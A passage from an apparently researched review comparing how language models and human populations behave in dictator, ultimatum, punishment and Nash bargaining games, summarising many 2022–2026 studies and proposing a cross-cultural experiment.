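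At the other extreme, GPT-5 mini gave up only 8% when it played for itself against an AI, but 92% when it advised people facing other people. That number depends heavily on the assumed cut-off of 25%. In the mixture of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 30% accept any offer, so an offer of 8 would still earn a proposer about 28 on average, less than half of the 60 she could earn by offering 33. Among the Machiguenga or the Tsimane, who accepted almost every offer, an offer of 8 might have earned more than an equal split.

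### Ten models in an Indian village experiment

Comparisons with people are easier when both get the same instructions. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues (2011) had run in villages in Northeast India. The villagers divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, worth roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and wrote a dictator version of the game. They tested each model 150 times on each combination of game, stake and initial wealth.

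Andersen and colleagues wrote the instructions to strongly encourage low offers, because they wanted to see how people respond to small shares. They explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer should offer the minimum. The villagers offered 19% on average, well below the 40% or so found in most experiments.

The next table gives the models' averages for the stakes the villagers also played for. The last column shows the estimated change in the ultimatum offer when the prompt included a sentence asking the model to respond as if it were human.

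| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Effect of the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | +0.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | −2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | +21 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | −7 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | +5 points |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | +15 points |
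| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | +30 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | +3 points |

Two of the paper's model names are doubtful. The model identifiers in its appendix show that "GPT-5.1" was the GPT-5 release of August 2025 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Polachek and colleagues collected the answers between February 2025 and January 2026, and newer versions have since replaced these models.

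Only the first five models in the table offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to account for how the possibility of refusal changes the game. This fits Kimi K1.5 well, since it gave away 37% when the other player had no say and 6% when that player could refuse. The Tsimane, the Orma and the Hadza, by contrast, all offered more in the ultimatum game.

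The conclusion is less secure than it looks because the two sets of instructions aren't equally persuasive. The dictator instructions state only that giving the minimum earns the most, while the ultimatum instructions include a long argument that the responder should accept anything. A model that relies on this argument may offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it can work out what a refusal does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a doubtful case because its two averages are close and their order depends on the stake. With 2,000 rupees to divide, it gave 20% as dictator and offered 40% as proposer.

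### Stakes, wealth and "human-like" offers

The villagers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, from 24% of 20 rupees down to 12% of 20,000. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro also lowered its offers steadily, and it started at 6%. The model labelled Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14% at the same four stakes, from lowest to highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40% in all 600 answers at the two middle stakes, then 30% in all 300 answers at 20,000 rupees. People presumably offer smaller shares at higher stakes because refusing would cost the responder more money. The jumps in the Opus and Sonnet offers are unlikely to come from a similar calculation.

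Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had either nothing or 493 rupees, about the average that some of the villagers had earned beforehand. Wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned wealth. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 reduced their offers by about 15 points.

The test of "human-like" decisions measured only the effect of repeating a request, because every prompt already began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. The extra sentence, placed near the end, raised offers in seven of the ten models. Polachek and colleagues read this as sensitivity to wording, since many of the models already offered more than the villagers and the request moved them further away. But the model labelled Opus 4.1 raised its offers from 20% to around 40%, which is far from what the villagers offered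 but close to the average in most human experiments. The request may have moved this model towards what people usually offer, regardless of what people offered when given these instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. With the request repeated, it offered 30% in all 1,500 answers, at every stake and both wealth levels.

### Giving when nobody can refuse

People give away about 28% on average in the dictator game, according to a meta-analysis by Engel (2011). Most of the eight models that Einwiller and colleagues tested in 2025 tended to split evenly, and when a model departed from an even split, it usually gave away more than half. The exception was the small Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept the larger share more often than the others did.

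Wang and colleagues compared four models with a large set of human players. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model all gave more than people did in the dictator game. Of these three, only Qwen also offered more than people in the ultimatum game, while the other two made offers similar to people's. Their results across the two games are what one would expect of a model that offers about half whether or not the other player can refuse.

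Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o passed a kind of Turing test in every game they ran. The test compares one sampled answer from the model with one from the human players to see which is more typical of people. A model can pass easily by giving the same common human answer every time, as GPT-4o did with its $50 dictator gifts.

Some models don't split evenly. In the Indian design, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave nearly half as dictators, even though they were told that giving the minimum would earn them the most. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing, and the model labelled Opus 4.1 gave 4%. These two may be less generous by default, or more likely to follow the hint in the instructions. A neutral version of the same game would help separate these explanations.

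### How easily a default moves

Companies that build products on language models usually add a system prompt, so their customers may see different behaviour from what a bare prompt produces. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight system prompts in the dictator game, none of them written to influence how a model divides money. Four were empty or very short, and the other four were long prompts associated with DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts made little difference to most models. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, and the Claude prompt had no significant effect.

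Emotional cues can also change how much models offer by default. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on dictator games with $5 to $15 to divide, using several equivalent wordings of the instructions. It reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more when the researchers induced sadness. The same cue had weaker and less consistent effects on other models.

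A suggested number may matter even more to someone who uses a negotiation product. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a contribution already filled in. How closely models followed that value depended more on the prompt's wording than on which model was playing. They followed it more when the line read like an instruction than when it read like permission. The study used games about contributing to a group, so the size of the effect may not carry over to bargaining. It is still a good reason to check a product's hidden instructions for suggested values before treating its offers as the model's own.

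### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. These games lasted several rounds, which gives a proposer a reason to be generous early. The most advanced models played each game only once against each programmed opponent, so the average for each one is imprecise.

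The study helps to explain why GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment while the full GPT-5 offered 45% in the Indian design, despite instructions that favoured low offers. In games where players choose whether to cooperate, GPT-5 mini cooperated 6% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A small model can evidently play very differently from larger ones with nearly the same name, so its offers shouldn't be treated as representative of theirs.

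The most recent evidence is *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and two versions of GPT-5.6. It gave each model the rules of seven economic games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and compared the model's first moves with those of players from more than 50 countries. It measured how far, on average, a model's answers would have to move on a scale from 0 to 100 to match the distribution of human answers. Resampling the human answers gives a distance of about 2. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.3. The older DeepSeek V3.2 was closer than all three, at 16.9, so newer models are not reliably closer to people.

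These scores average over all the games and do not show whether a model offered too much or too little. Some of the other models have results for single games. Tencent's HY3 came within 9 points of people as an ultimatum proposer but was 25 points away as a dictator. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. None of these studies gives an average offer for a model released in the second half of 2026.

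Huang and colleagues also asked the models to describe how a population would play. With this prompt, the distance from the human answers fell to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5, 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models describe human play far better than they reproduce it by default, so a lack of information about how people divide money explains little of the gap.

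## When do models refuse an unfair offer?

Most of the models that economists have tested as responders would accept lower offers than people do, and some would accept almost any offer. When the same kinds of model can pay to punish an unfair split between others, several are stricter than people. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

### The smallest share six models would accept

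Araujo and Uhlig asked their six models for the lowest acceptable share of a pie, with the same stakes and pairings as in their proposer experiment. They asked a model playing for itself what it "would accept", and a model advising a person what that person "should accept". The table shows each model's average answer, followed by estimates for a $10 pie calculated from the paper's most detailed regression.

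| Model | Average threshold | For itself, offer from an AI | For itself, offer from a person | Advising, offer from an AI | Advising, offer from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 19% | 12% | 11% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 16% | 19% | 27% | 13% | no estimate |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 23% | 69% | 50% | 50% |
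| Mistral 7B | 47% | 46% | 47% | 44% | 47% |

Students refuse an offer of 20% about half the time, so a typical student's threshold is close to 20%. Four of the six models have a lower average threshold, and GPT-5 mini would accept as little as about two cents out of $10. The gap may be larger than it looks, because these models stated a minimum in advance, and people tend to refuse more often when they do that.

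Mistral and the small Llama are at the other extreme. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a threshold of 47% requires an α of about 7, while the highest value they assumed for anyone was 4. The small Llama told people to accept nothing below half, which no value of α can produce. When a person makes the offer, its estimated minimum is 69%, which would mean refusing even an equal split. That estimate is doubtful because Araujo and Uhlig had only 597 usable answers from this model, out of a full set of at least 800.

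A tenfold increase in the pie lowered the average threshold by about 7 percentage points for DeepSeek, 6 for Gemma and 5 for the small Llama. This makes sense for anyone who cares about money, because refusing 20% of $10,000 costs $2,000. The thresholds of GPT-5 mini and Mistral hardly changed. The large Llama's threshold rose with the pie when it played for itself against another AI, from 2% of $10 to, according to the regression, about half of $10,000. In the other three situations, its threshold never exceeded about 7%.

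*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites experiments in which people generally avoid proposing offers that they would refuse themselves. Each of the six models also offers more, on average, than the minimum it would accept, and the models that offer more tend to have higher minimums. The gap can be large. With $10 to divide with another AI, the large Llama offered about 92% and would have accepted as little as 2%.

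### A minimum of one dollar

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, every model except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than the human players would. GPT-4o always set its minimum at $1 out of $100 and still passed their version of the Turing test, so $1 must have been a fairly common answer among the human players too.

The prompts included an example in which the responder accepts $40, which could have raised the stated minimums, although it evidently did not affect GPT-4o's answers. In the multiple-choice version, the options went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o could not give its usual answer of $1. These steps may explain some of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to the answer format.

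Smaller and older models have also accepted low offers. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma 7B split amounts of 2 to 10 units, repeating each configuration 100 times. As responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. They estimate its aversion to being behind (α) at 0.45 and its aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.54. They put typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. The model's choices therefore seem to reflect more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people.

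The α estimate is probably too high. A value of 0.45 implies rejecting offers below about 24% of the pie, but a responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. The estimate is probably inflated because offers came in whole units, so the smallest positive offer from a pie of 2 is half. A lower α would make the contrast with people stronger.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) also found lower α and higher β in models than in people. The exception was LLaMa 2 13B, which refused every offer and so received a very large α. No value of α would make a responder refuse an equal split, so the model's refusals look more like a failure to understand the game than a strong dislike of being behind.

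Another theory fits a model that makes generous offers but accepts very small ones. *Social preferences or moral concerns* describes a player who may dislike inequality and may also care about what would happen if everyone acted as she does. If she has only the moral concern, she offers more as it grows, but her rejection threshold stays at zero. GPT-4o makes roughly human offers and accepts as little as $1, which is closer to this pattern than to anything in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Only the behaviour matches, since a model could make the same choices by following one habit for offers and another for acceptances.

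### Offers of more than half

Neither Araujo and Uhlig nor Wang and colleagues could detect refusals of hyper-fair offers, because both asked only for the minimum acceptable offer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject* (2022) tested early language models on every whole-number offer from 0 to 10 out of 10, with named players. The largest model rarely accepted 0 or 1 and almost always accepted 5 or more. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate, so we can't infer anything about fairness from their refusals.

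These results do not include the refusals of very generous offers that anthropologists recorded among the Au and the Gnau. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* points out that people elsewhere may also refuse such offers because they seem manipulative or insincere. A model that accepts every offer above half would not reproduce either kind of refusal, though results from one early model are weak evidence about current ones.

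### Paying to punish unfairness to others

In a third-party punishment game, an observer can give up some of her money to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which two players earn 30 points together and one of them divides the points. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. The observer has 10 points and can pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Punishment doesn't change the other player's share.

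Liu and colleagues had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 model agents each make 60 of these decisions. The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. At average levels of unfairness and cost, the odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds. If people punished a certain division 20% of the time, o3-mini would punish it about 75% of the time. The odds were 35 times the human odds for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

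People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high. At 16:14 the other player gets 47% of the points. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models demanded less than that on average as responders.

People also punished less when punishing cost more. The models generally responded less to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the cost rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two and behaved more like people overall.

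Part of the gap between models and people comes from the experiment's design, which required both to rate their emotional state before each decision. When Liu and colleagues removed the ratings, punishment fell, and it fell more for GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than for people. The human half of this test had only 76 participants, who saw more unequal divisions than the models did, so the effect sizes are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use emotion-like states to decide. A simpler explanation is that asking how a division feels suggests that it deserves a reaction.

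A smaller experiment with a similar game complicates the claim that models punish more than people do. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished the most and largely ignored the cost, while Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were close to the human average, although they punished very unfair divisions more than people did. High punishment is common among these models but not universal. Its level also depends on the set-up, since GPT-3.5 was far above the human average in the larger study.

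### Accepting for oneself and enforcing for others

GPT-4o would accept $1 out of $100 as a responder in the ultimatum game, but as an observer in third-party punishment experiments it reliably punished people who gave someone else an unfair share. These results are compatible because the ultimatum game measures how much unfairness a player will tolerate toward herself, which can differ from the standard she enforces for others. For example, a person who lets a friend underpay her may still object when the friend underpays someone else.

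The two games also differ in how much a player gives up. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80. An observer in the punishment game may be able to take away all of the divider's 20 points without giving up any of her own, and even when punishing requires the most points, she keeps one. In Liu and colleagues' version, the two players had also earned the points together, so each had a better claim to half than an ultimatum responder has to half of a sum the experimenter provides.

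A dislike of being behind does not explain the models' punishments well. The observer has only 10 points, so she is behind both players even after a 15:15 split and might punish the divider to reduce the gap. The three-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives each gap half weight. Moving from 15:15 to 16:14 therefore makes punishment more attractive by only α/2 points, where α is the weight on being behind. That is half a point if α is 1. The price of punishing ranges from 0 to 9 points, so it should matter much more. But the models reacted strongly to the change in the division and weakly to the price, as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split.

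Not every model shows this contrast between accepting and enforcing, so a model's willingness to accept low offers doesn't by itself predict how it will judge what happens to someone else. As a responder, Qwen 2.5 7B accepted smaller offers than people did, and it rarely punished as an observer, so it was lenient in both roles. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model in Wang and colleagues' experiments that didn't accept smaller offers than people did, and it was also the harshest punisher.

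### What a refusal is evidence of

Even among people, refusing an offer does not prove a concern for fairness. *Ultimatum game* (2023) cites experiments where people who refused low offers did not behave generously in other games, and it shows that regret could explain several results that researchers usually attribute to fairness. One useful test is the mini-ultimatum game, where the proposer has only two offers to choose from. If a responder refuses 20 when the proposer could have offered 50, but accepts 20 when the proposer could only have offered 10 instead, a dislike of unequal outcomes cannot explain the difference, because the inequality is the same in both cases.

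Models may also be imitating published results. *Sparks of Rationality* asked models to accept or reject every offer below half. When its researchers induced sadness or disgust, most models refused more often, as people do. The researchers suggest this may reflect how much has been written about the ultimatum game, including in the models' training data.

Araujo and Uhlig considered the same possibility, which they call "Parrot Mode", and concluded from the models' stated reasons that it played little or no role. Stated reasons are weak evidence, and the thresholds are more informative. A model that copied the typical experimental result would refuse an offer of 20% about half the time, which GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o do not. But they could be copying the textbook solution of accepting any positive amount, which is just as easy to find in print. Neither low nor high thresholds therefore rule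 out imitation.

A prompt can also suggest the answer. In the punishment game of *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (2024), the prompt calls a 19:11 split "an unfair distribution", describes the cost of punishing as low, and gives the model a score for sensitivity to injustice. A model that punishes after reading this may only be acting on the description. Liu and colleagues' test without the emotion ratings better isolates the prompt's influence, because the rest of the model's task stayed the same. They also had a separate group of people solve simple sums on the same kind of grid that others used to rate their emotions. The sums did not increase punishment, so among people the effect came from the emotional question, not the extra step.

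*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* uses two designs to test Llama 3.3 70B as a responder to offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. In one, the prompt includes six worked examples, and the researchers vary how many of them end in acceptance, from none to all. If a model refuses less often when more of the examples end in acceptance, its refusals are largely a response to suggestion.

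The other design changes the model's internal activity and leaves the prompt alone. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features with readable labels. The features most active during the game concerned payoffs, cooperation and the language of negotiation. A less active one concerned descriptions of research experiments, which fits the idea that the model recognises the game, though it could recognise an experiment without copying its results. The researchers then strengthened a feature related to altruism. Because the prompt stayed the same, any change in refusals would have to come from that intervention.

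They also trained a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect a chosen trait from the model's internal activity. It is less useful for this question because they labeled every accepted offer in its training data "high altruism" and every refused offer "low altruism". A completely selfish responder would also accept every positive offer, so the probe cannot separate altruism from self-interest.

Researchers can also measure the norm separately from the decision. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* asked people how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer from a model that divides $10 for someone else. Researchers could ask a model the same questions and compare its ratings with its own choices as responder. If it rated refusing $2 as appropriate but accepted $2 itself, its ratings would reflect the norm, but it would not be enforcing that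 norm on its own behalf. GPT-4o would be a good model to try first because it has a $1 minimum and punishes on behalf of others.

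## How do people and models divide a surplus when both sides make claims?

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously state how much of a pie they want. If the claims add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what she claimed. Otherwise, each gets her disagreement payoff, which is zero in the simplest version. With a pie of 100, players who claim 55 and 40 get those amounts, and the remaining 5 is lost. If they claim 55 and 50, both get nothing.

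A player's best claim depends on what they expect the other player to claim. For example, a player who expects the other to claim 70 does best by claiming 30. Any pair of claims that adds up to 100 is stable once both players expect it, so a shared norm can determine the outcome even among people who care only about money.

Free-form bargaining is closer to everyday negotiation. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) let players chat and make as many proposals as they liked within a time limit, and any agreement was binding. Galeotti and colleagues preferred this format partly because neither side starts in a weaker strategic position, whereas the responder in an ultimatum game does.

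### Nash's solution and its rivals

Nash also proposed a rule for what two bargainers should agree on. If x and y are their payoffs and d1 and d2 their disagreement payoffs, they should choose the division that maximises

(x − d1)(y − d2)

Suppose the pie is 100 and the disagreement payoffs are 20 and 0. If the first player gets x, the second gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains over disagreement is (x − 20)(100 − x). This product is largest when the two factors are equal, at x = 60. The first player then gets 60 and the second 40, for a product of 40 × 40 = 1,600. An equal split gives only 30 × 50 = 1,500. In effect, the first player keeps the 20 she would have had anyway, and the two share the remaining 80 equally.

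Under an equal-split norm, each player gets 50 regardless of the 20. A third rule, which economists call "deal-me-out", also splits the surplus equally unless that would leave one player with less than her disagreement payoff. In that case, she gets exactly that payoff and the other player takes the rest.

| Situation, with 100 tokens to divide | Nash solution | Equal payoffs | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|---|
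| Disagreement pays 0 and 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Disagreement pays 20 and 0 | 60–40 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Disagreement pays 60 and 0 | 80–20 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Disagreement pays 0 and 0, but tokens are worth twice as much to the first player | 50–50 | 33–67 | 33–67 |

All three rules give the same split in the first row, so a player who claims 50 in a symmetric game could be following any of them. We can tell which norm a person or model follows only when the disagreement payoffs or the values are unequal.

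### What students in Paris and Tokyo agreed on

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, created such inequalities. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, and gave each pair five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens. The hens laid eggs that the players sold for real money. Players had a new partner in each of twelve rounds. Across the rounds, the researchers varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, how much tax the player paid and how many hens the player would get without a deal. Both players could see all of this.

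Nash derived his rule from five axioms, and the students respected three. They almost never left hens undivided, and in the one fully symmetric round, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. Taxing only earnings beyond what players would have agreed on anyway made little difference, as Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives requires.

The students clearly broke the fourth axiom, scale invariance, which implies that the division of hens shouldn't depend on how many eggs they lay. In one round, each player would get 30 hens without a deal, but one player's hens laid twice as many eggs. The Nash solution is still 75 hens each. In 59 of the 92 deals, the player with the more productive hens took 50 and the other took 100, so that both earned the same. Only 15 deals gave them 75 each.

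About 15% of the deals violated the last axiom, individual rationality, which requires that nobody accept less than her disagreement payoff. Nash and later theorists considered this axiom too obvious to discuss. The round most like the worked example had equally productive hens and disagreement payoffs of 90 and 30.

| Deal | Rule it matches | Paris (42 deals) | Tokyo (34 deals) |
|---|---|---|---|
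| 105–45 | Nash solution | 8 | 7 |
| 100–50 | none of the three | 11 | 14 |
| 90–60 | deal-me-out | 3 | 0 |
| 75–75 | equal payoffs | 10 | 4 |
| Other | | 10 | 9 |

In the 14 deals at 75–75, one player gave up 15 for the sake of equality. The popularity of 100–50 is harder to interpret, because it might be a rounded version of the Nash solution or a habit from several earlier rounds, where 100–50 was the most common deal and gave both players equal earnings.

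Over all twelve rounds, 46% of deals gave both players equal payoffs, the most common result, while 28% matched the Nash solution. Deal-me-out was closest to the actual deals on average, because the unequal deals usually gave the stronger player at least her disagreement payoff. Equal deals were also rarer when they required the stronger player to give up a large share of her disagreement payoff, and no pair chose one in the round where she would have lost 62% of it.

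Disagreement payoffs, which players receive if they make no deal, affected the split, but less than Nash's rule predicts. Under that rule, raising a player's disagreement payoff by one hen should raise her share of the deal by half a hen. Navarro and Veszteg estimate an increase of about 0.1 hens in most rounds and about 0.3 hens in the five rounds where an equal split would have left someone worse off than no deal. About 14% of pairs reached no agreement. In most of those pairs, the weaker player refused to earn less than her partner, even when the offer was worth more than her disagreement payoff, much as people reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

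### Do the two cities differ?

Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the results barely differ between the two cities. That is fair for the ranking of the rules, since deal-me-out fits best in both, but their counts also show that people in Paris sacrificed money more often. In the five rounds where equality conflicted with individual rationality, 45% of the Paris deals left one player worse off than no deal, against 28% in Tokyo, and the Paris figure was higher in each of those rounds. The same people played several of these rounds, so the evidence is weaker than 404 deals would suggest, and the design can't show that culture caused the difference.

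This evidence is far more limited than the evidence on the ultimatum game, which covers 25 countries and fifteen small-scale societies. A comparison of students in two rich capitals can't show whether people such as the Machiguenga or the Au would take a disagreement payoff into account.

### Models in equal positions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a symmetric Nash demand game, in which both players get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pie. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41% of the pie, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. When models from different companies played each other, average claims ranged from 32 to 51%, regardless of how cooperative the models were in other games.

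Two players who each claim 41 leave 18 unclaimed, an outcome that fits none of the three rules. The same Anthropic models kept 50 to 60% when they proposed splits in the ultimatum game. Their low claims therefore look more like caution about the two claims exceeding the total than a view about what each side deserves. Because the game is symmetric, it could not have shown which norm the models followed even if they had all claimed half.

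### Models in unequal positions

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing unequal disagreement payoffs in *LLM Rationalis?*. A buyer willing to pay up to $235,000 for a house negotiates with a seller who will take no less than $225,000. In an earlier experiment with this scenario, people typically settled at $230,000, which splits the gain equally. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models, all now superseded, negotiate against copies of themselves 100 times each. They then rewrote the prompts so that one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative to a deal, with little or much time pressure. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars.

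| Model | No stated advantage | Seller strong | Seller weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225.0 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 228.5 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.3 | 235.0 |

A seller with a good alternative should get a higher price than one with a bad alternative, but no model showed this pattern, and o4-mini showed the reverse. The two GPT-4.1 models settled at higher prices in all six scenarios, whichever side had the advantage, so they seem to have reacted to the added text rather than to which side was stronger. The results don't fit an equal-split norm either, since many of the deals gave one side the entire gain. There are no human results for the unequal scenarios, so we can't compare the models with people on this point.

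Newer models do respond to an advantage, at least when the prompt states it as a number. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract by alternating offers. Each prompt stated how much value a deal would lose for each side with every round of delay. The side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more, and these rates explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. But the models split the gain more evenly than theory predicts. Buyers got about 51% where theory predicts about 25%, and about 71% where it predicts about 91%.

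Both results are closer to an equal split than the prediction is. A pull towards equality would produce this pattern, but so would models only partly working out what patience is worth. A shared equality norm also fits poorly with the differences between companies' models. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Both sides got nothing if bargaining failed, so the experiment doesn't show how these models treat a disagreement payoff.

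In 19% of their negotiations, the three weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, although their prompts told them to reject such offers. Students in Paris and Tokyo sometimes accepted less than their disagreement payoff too, but their sacrifices made the outcome more equal. The models' losses look like mistakes, because the rate of money-losing contracts fell to 0.6% in the middle tier and to zero in the most capable tier.

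A study that uses the Nash solution as its baseline can still fail to distinguish between the norms. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two models act as buyer and seller and submit offers simultaneously over several rounds. Both sides get zero if they fail to agree, so the Nash baseline is an equal split of the gain.

Prices and totals can also hide differences in how people and models bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and models played the same game and their overall gains could look similar, but people made concessions for fairness, whereas models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers.

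### Equal, envy-free or efficient

Researchers can also study a norm by asking directly for a fair division, without bargaining. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) did this in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, using goods that people value differently. In one of their examples, Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25 (names added).

| Division | Ann's value | Bob's value | Property |
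|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the third good, Bob the first | 35 | 35 | Equal |
| Ann gets the first good, Bob the second | 45 | 40 | Envy-free: neither prefers the other's share |
| Ann gets the first and third, Bob the second | 80 | 40 | Efficient, with the highest total |

The equal division wastes a good that both would like, and Ann would rather have Bob's share. People often choose such divisions anyway. In one problem from an earlier experiment by Herreiner and Puppe, 33% of people picked the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o picked it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In another problem, 55% of people used a small sum of money to make the result perfectly equal, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers. Overall, the models preferred efficient or envy-free divisions.

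This may reflect a weaker preference for equality in some of the four models but not others. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one problem. These two had apparently failed to find the equal division on their own. The models' explanations often described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality. Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal division even from the menu, so a different preference is more plausible for them.

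All four models date from 2024, and more capable ones may find equal divisions more easily. The models also acted as outside planners. Having a stake in the result changed the models' answers, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it, but made no significant difference to people's.

### An experiment that would separate the norms

None of these studies compares models with people from several cultures in a game with unequal disagreement payoffs. A fairly simple experiment could make this comparison. People in several societies, including some that rarely refuse low ultimatum offers and some that refuse hyper-fair ones, would divide 100 tokens in each of the four situations in the first table above. Models would play the same situations with the same instructions. Both people and models would play a demand game and a free-form version, because a low claim in the demand game may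 reflect only caution.

Players should also switch roles, because in the bargaining games of *GLEE* (2024), people did much better than models in one role and considerably worse in the other. Models could also play against real human choices without a live partner. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B played a game of simultaneous claims against choices people had made in an earlier experiment.

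The most useful measurement would be how much a player's share rises when her disagreement payoff rises by one token and nothing else changes. The rise is zero for someone who always splits equally and 0.5 for someone who follows the Nash bargaining solution. The students in Paris and Tokyo fell between about 0.1 and 0.3. A model with a value near 0.2 would resemble those students in this respect, even if it claimed half in every symmetric game.

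## Which human population do the models' defaults resemble?

Researchers sometimes assume that a language model bargains like someone from a WEIRD population (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) unless the prompt names another culture. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 play bargaining games as a member of each of six small-scale societies. It used the model's default answers as "the WEIRD benchmark" without checking whether Western players give those answers. Surveys of values support the assumption fairly well, but bargaining games mostly do not.

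### Survey answers closest to the United States

The main evidence that models resemble Western populations comes from *Which Humans?* by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023). They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics, family and trust. They asked each question 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, then to those from a group that includes Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

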